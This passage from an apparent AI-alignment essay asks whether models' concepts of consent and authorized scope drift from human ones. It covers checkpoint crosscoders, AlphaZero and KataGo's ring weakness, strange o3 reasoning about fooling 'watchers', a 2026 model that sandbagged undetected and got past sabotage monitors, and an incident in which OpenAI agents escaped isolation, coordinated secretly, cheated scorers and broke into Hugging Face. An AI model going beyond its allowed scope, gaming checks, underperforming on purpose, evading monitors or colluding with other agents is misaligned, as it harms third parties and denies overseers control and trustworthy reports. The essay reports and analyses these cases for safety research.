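These comparisons use finished models, so they can't show how smoothly a concept develops within one. For that, researchers can extract features from successive checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this for two models from the Pythia family, which have 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a *crosscoder*, a small network that learns a single list of features for all the checkpoints at once:

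$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_{\text{enc}}^\theta a^\theta(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^\theta f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}^\theta.$$

Here $a^\theta(x)$ is the model's activations on text $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$, and $f(x)$ gives the strength of each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. The second equation rebuilds the activations of each checkpoint from the shared features, using a separate vector for each feature at each checkpoint. Training penalises unnecessary features, so a feature that a checkpoint doesn't use gets a vector close to zero there. Researchers can therefore see when a feature appears or fades by tracking the length of its vector across checkpoints.

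Most of the features that formed during training began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before then, the models were mostly learning how often words and pairs of words occur. Some features reached full strength abruptly and others gradually, and Ge and colleagues don't give a simple rule for which features did so abruptly. They found that features that respond to the previous token arose first, at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features for induction and for context came later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

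More complex features also tended to peak later. Another model scored 100 features for complexity, and these scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, so complexity explains only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

It is harder to judge how abruptly the late features appeared, because Ge and colleagues used every available checkpoint from the first 10,000 steps but only eight from step 47,000 onwards. Those eight are almost 14,000 steps apart, nearly a tenth of training, so a feature that formed in 500 steps could look the same as one that took 10,000. The evidence is therefore weakest for the complex features, which matter most if consent resembles them more than the simple ones.

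Around step 1,000, most features turned almost perpendicular to their old directions. Afterwards they turned slowly. A feature can respond to the same text while the model encodes it differently, so a change of direction isn't in itself an ontology shift. But a company that monitors a feature along a fixed direction would need to update its monitor as training continued. If the feature turns by an angle $\theta$, the monitor picks up only $\cos\theta$ of its strength, or half at 60 degrees.

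Most features lasted a long time once they had formed, which supports the continuity reply. But a model can start relying on different features while doing the same task. For instance, when the smaller model had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk", three features each contributed the most at different points in training.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features can keep changing after a model's accuracy has levelled off. Features from early in training detected particular tokens, while later ones detected more abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. A developer who watched only accuracy would have missed this change, as with the addition network.

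Model size matters as well as training time, as it did in the linear networks. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds of model size at which features for particular subjects emerge.

Results about individual features need some caution. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, extracted features from the same model several times, changing only the random starting point. In one case, only 30% of the features were the same. This is a particular problem for studies that extract features from each checkpoint separately, such as *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which matches the features of neighbouring checkpoints by how similarly they respond. A feature without a match may have disappeared from the model, or the second extraction may have missed it. The method of Ge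 and colleagues avoids this matching step, but a second run might still produce a different list. Failing to find a feature for consent is therefore poor evidence that a model has no concept of it.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Chess is the best place to test the far end of Olah's curve, because chess programs have been much stronger than people for years. McGrath and others found that AlphaZero acquired many human chess concepts, even though it learned only by playing against itself. This fits the rising part of the curve better than the Wikipedia comparisons do, since AlphaZero had no human data to copy the concepts from. The rules of chess seem to make some concepts useful to any strong player.

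Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They developed a way to extract such concepts from the network and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all of them got better at solving similar ones. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't have, but that people can learn it.

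This is one of the more hopeful results for the ontology-shift version. It suggests that people can learn some concepts that are new to them, so the curve may fall more slowly than Olah's phrase "quite alien" implies. However, the learners were four of the best players in the world rather than typical overseers, and they improved on positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. They might still disagree with AlphaZero about less typical positions, just as a person who recognises clear cases of consent may struggle with an unusual one. AlphaZero's strength also doesn't guarantee that its concepts are sound everywhere, since superhuman Go programs have lost to simple tricks.

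Chess also provides a way to test new concepts, because a concept that helps a player win more games is a better one for playing chess. The grandmasters could check their answers against a much stronger player. If an AI proposed a new concept of consent, nobody could test it by seeing who wins. People would have to decide whether the AI had improved the concept or replaced it with a different one, and a persuasive AI could influence that decision.

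### What similarity scores miss about harm and consent

The experiments above mostly concern objects, words, grammar and chess, where people largely agree on the right answer or can look it up. People disagree much more about consent, so a model's score needs to be compared with how often people agree with each other. For example, if two people give the same answer to 80% of odd-one-out questions about permission, a model that agrees with people 79% of the time is about as close to them as they are to each other.

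That model's concept could still differ from the human one in a dangerous way. If 1% of the questions involve forged approvals and the model gets all of them wrong, its score falls by at most one percentage point. These methods also measure only whether a model has a concept, so even a perfect score would not show that the concept guides the model's actions.

Researchers could learn more from the same methods by reporting results on the unusual cases separately, for models of increasing ability. If the fixed-mismatch version is right, even the weaker models should disagree with people about forged approvals, as long as they can understand the questions. If the ontology-shift version is right, the weaker models should agree with people and the stronger ones should start to disagree. Some of that disagreement might arise because the stronger models have better concepts, so researchers would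 also have to ask people whether they changed their minds after hearing the stronger model's reasons, and whether they still held the new view a month later.

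## Concept mismatches seen in systems in use

People have found some mismatches in working systems where nobody had planted them. These cases give a rough idea of how long a mismatch can stay hidden, what exposes it, and how well people can correct it.

### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In the board game Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill lies in judging which groups are in danger of capture. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned the game by playing against itself and is far better than any human. But it often fails to detect that a group is in danger when the group forms a ring.

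In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a weakness in KataGo, a Go program stronger than the best professionals, by training a second program only to beat a fixed copy of it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't react until the ring is lost. The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to most amateurs. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo with the same trick without a computer's help, and it also works on other superhuman Go programs.

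KataGo dates from 2019, so the flaw may have gone unnoticed for about three years. The researchers found it by deliberately searching for weaknesses, not through a jump in ability. Their search used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

KataGo gets stronger when it examines more positions before each move, and the number it examines is its number of *visits*. The table shows how often attackers won with ring tricks at different numbers of visits, before and after attempts to fix the flaw. The results for the later versions come from Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

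| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, after repairs | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, after repairs | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after more repairs | 65,536 | 56% |
| Experimental, after nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

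KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. When it examined about 2,400 times as many positions, it still lost most games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

To fix this weakness, KataGo's developer changed the program's training in December 2022 so that a small share of its practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) started from positions that contained the ring trick. KataGo then defended well against the original attacker, but when researchers trained the attacker further, it found slightly different rings that worked. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits.

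Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough repair. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat the eight earlier attackers, but it lost 42% of its games to the ninth. A newly trained attacker did even better at a lower number of visits, with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. The team also built a Go program with a different network architecture, and ring tricks beat it too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against itself may learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

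To a person, the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. In the notation used earlier, each repair corrected $f$ on the training positions without bringing it much closer to $f^*$ on other positions.

KataGo plays to win, so its mistake is about a fact of the game rather than its goal. Soares and Yudkowsky expect reality to correct such mistakes, but in KataGo's case this happened only where the training games tested them. So a very capable system can have a poor concept even of something factual, which their argument doesn't lead one to expect.

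The rules of Go settle every dispute about whether a group is lost, a program can play millions of practice games, and losing them harms nobody. If attempts to repair KataGo's mistake fail even under these good conditions, a few hundred forged log entries may not be enough to teach the server agent what approval means. More hopefully, people far weaker than KataGo can recognise its mistake as soon as they see it.

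### Odd words in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a *chain of thought*, gives people some idea of which concepts a model is using. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published excerpts from the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, in which some ordinary words seemed to have unusual meanings.

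*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) discusses several of these excerpts. One contains o3's reasoning about how to do badly on a task while appearing plausible to "watchers", which seems to mean people who might read its reasoning or check its work. Other passages are much harder to interpret because words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" recur without forming sentences.

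If a model gives ordinary words private meanings, people could read all its reasoning and still miss an important distinction. Odd wording in that reasoning could then be an early sign of an ontology shift, but it could also mean nothing. 1a3orn lists six possible explanations for the wording and some evidence that would help distinguish them.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The words belong to a more efficient language | Removing them hurts performance a lot |
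| They are useless habits that training reinforced by accident | Removing them does little or no harm |
| They help the model break out of repetitive reasoning | They come in long blocks, and removing them does some harm |
| The model is hiding its reasoning from people | They are more common when people are likely to be checking |
| The model's language drifted at random | Training the model to write normally costs nothing |
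| Two learned habits conflict | They appear mainly on unusual questions |

There is some evidence against deliberate hiding. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in normal text, but only 6,943 times as common in its reasoning about alignment puzzles, where the model had more reason to expect that someone was checking.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on difficult science questions. All the reasoning models except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote illegible passages and then returned to normal prose for the answer. DeepSeek's R1, for example, began a chemistry problem in plain English, drifted into phrases like "sulfuric Isaac", and still gave a numerical answer. The model that R1 was built from almost never wrote like this, so reinforcement learning was probably responsible.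 Model size made little difference.

The illegible text does seem to help. When Jose cut off the reasoning of the model QwQ where it became hard to read and made it answer at once, it gave 36% more wrong answers. However, this also removed everything after that point, so the model may have done worse partly because it had less room to reason.

In another of Jose's tests, which is more informative about concepts, QwQ answered each question 100 times, and the legibility of its reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (0.061 on average). If the model had found concepts that work better than human ones, its illegible attempts should have been more accurate. Jose thinks the odd text probably helps indirectly, perhaps by giving the model extra steps of computation. This seems the most plausible explanation for the repetitive passages. The word "watchers" has a clear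 meaning, but a commenter on 1a3orn's article found that meaning unsurprising, since anyone writing down their thoughts might consider who would read them.

People found the odd words by reading the models' reasoning, and they didn't need a capability jump to find them. It is less clear whether developers have corrected the problem. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant claimed that newer models write this way less often or not at all. Another replied that published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still contain "marinade" and "illusions", possibly because those models were built on the same base model as o3.

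Reasoning can also be readable but leave out what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and has more control over what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's standard tests showed a decline in how much the reasoning reveals about misbehaviour.

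Astra also uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

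### Agents outside their authorized scope

Of the concepts relevant to alignment, authorized scope has the most worrying recent record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic, for example, has reported agents that escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on their tasks.

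The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

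Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answers they needed, but they believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

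The agents became more capable that week by working together, although nobody released a stronger model. METR thinks they reached several milestones that no agent of similar ability would have reached alone. The message board behind the attack began on the evening of 8 July, over 50 agents had joined it within a few hours, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The agents improved in one kind of ability rather than in general, but they improved quickly compared with OpenAI's response. As in the earlier example of a language model run in a loop with long-term memory, the agents could reach new situations without any change to their weights.

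The tendency behind the attack developed more gradually. OpenAI later analysed a training run that had contributed to the model most responsible, and found that complex cheating and serious unauthorized communication became more common during the run. A developer tracking those rates could have seen the problem growing, but OpenAI's researchers had to improve their monitors after the incident, when they knew what to look for.

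### How long detection took

The dates of three events show how far detection lagged behind.

| What OpenAI's agents did | Date in 2026 | OpenAI realised | OpenAI told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started leaving each other unauthorized messages | 12 May | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Opened non-public files on an Australian government portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Gained access to Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July |

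The first unauthorized message came 68 days before the security alert that led OpenAI to discover the activity. The Australian government learned about the opened files after 84 days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

An internal team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. But the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service that the agents had been using, which happened to erase the messages. They then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

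Most of the delay was therefore between noticing the behaviour and understanding it. Better monitoring would help, but only if the right people could work out what the alerts meant. This can be hard. In METR's investigation, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about \$400,000 in computing credits, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI models because there was so much material.

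The continuity reply requires people to correct a problem before the next system arrives. OpenAI released Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available, 114 days after the first unauthorized message. Detecting the problem took 68 of those days, which left 46 to investigate and retrain.

### Wrong concept, weak concept or mistake

The agents may have had the wrong concept of authorized scope, or they may have had the right one and given it too little weight. They may also have been mistaken about the facts. Some evidence supports each explanation, and more than one could be true.

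The best evidence that some agents had a wrong concept is that they treated one another's approval as permission. They developed signals such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "GO" to coordinate their work. One agent found credentials for another company's service and reasoned that it could look at what they gave access to, because nobody on the board had told it to hold. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. The server agent made a similar mistake, but relied on a log entry rather than on other agents' approval.

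Their use of the word "poisoned" may be evidence of the same thing. They used it for agents that had already seen an answer by cheating, because they thought the scorer would disqualify such agents. So the word was about what the scorer could detect rather than whether the agent had done anything wrong.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training in which some agents were allowed to work together. If so, the agents might have learned that collaboration is fine in general, when they were meant to learn that it is fine only with permission.

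However, there is stronger evidence that agents recognised the limits and ignored them. METR says the agents realised the attack was outside their scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. In OpenAI's account, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Like the models with emergent misalignment, these agents seem to have had the relevant concept and acted against it.

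A few agents respected some limits. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader quotes an agent that judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another reader thanks an agent for vetoing a plan to deceive people, although the same agent had helped start the attack.

The agents also didn't realize that the scorer checked only the final answer. If they had, most would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. This mistake explains why they wanted the information, but not why they were willing to break into another company to get it.

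Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time in a sealed copy of the test. For example, suppose 60 of 100 agents normally go beyond their scope.

- If the number falls to 10 when the instructions say that other agents can't grant permission, the agents probably had the wrong concept.
- If it stays near 60 but falls to 10 when agents can report a task as impossible without losing anything, they probably understood the limit and gave it too little weight.
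- If it falls to 10 when they learn how the scorer works, a factual mistake was probably driving them.

A clearer instruction could also work by making agents care more about a limit they already understood. The researchers should also ask fresh copies of the model to sort actions into permitted and forbidden ones, including cases where other agents approve but the operator doesn't. An agent that sorts these correctly but still breaks the rules understands the concept.

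METR could not do this because OpenAI had locked away the model most responsible, and the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Several people in the forum discussion complained that the investigation covered only part of the agents' activity and that OpenAI could redact the report. In late July, just before agreeing the terms of the investigation with OpenAI, METR had urged companies to investigate the underlying "motives" in serious cases, ideally with independent researchers.

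Measures of misconduct can also fail to detect that an agent has a wrong concept. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents partly by how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its intended scope, which is sensible if the aim is to find agents that ignore limits. But an agent that sincerely thinks a colleague's approval is enough would get a low rating, even if it did as much damage as an agent that knew it was exceeding its scope.

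AI reviewers may share the mismatch with the agents they review. METR read the transcripts mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. A reviewing model suggested that an earlier review might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the board. The reviewing model made the same mistake about permission that the agents may have made.

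Most of the evidence about what the agents understood comes from their written reasoning. If Astra had been involved, investigators might have found fewer admissions there. OpenAI says it needs ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its chain of thought.

### Warnings or evidence about the wrong systems

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", and the events fit the continuity reply fairly well. The agents exceeded their scope before they could do anything irreversible. OpenAI then locked away the model, delayed some training, isolated its test environments more strictly and increased its work on alignment and monitoring. It reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI ran these tests on its own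 model, though, and if the flags depend partly on written reasoning, some of the improvement may come from Astra revealing less.

The incident also counts somewhat against the simplest form of the sharp left turn argument, in which systems behave well until a jump in ability. These agents behaved badly before any such jump, and people could see it once they looked. Soares could reply that people saw only the mismatches that happened to surface early, and that correcting those would not show that the rest are harmless.

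The strongest reason for caution is that OpenAI took 68 days to discover what the agents were doing, even though they did little to hide it. METR found that their attempts to tamper with records were almost always meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. They also seemed unconcerned that anybody might read their reasoning, in which they openly discussed cheating. A system that tried to avoid detection could have stayed hidden for much longer, so the incident is weak evidence that people would catch such a system in time.

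It is also too early to tell whether OpenAI has corrected the agents' concept of permission or only their behaviour in situations like this one. KataGo's first repair would have looked successful to anyone who tested it only against the original attacker. OpenAI could do the equivalent of training a new attacker by testing agents with kinds of false permission absent from their training, such as a forged instruction from a manager or a rule that expired the day before. If agents still overstep in those cases about as often as before, the repair has probably taught them little about permission itself.
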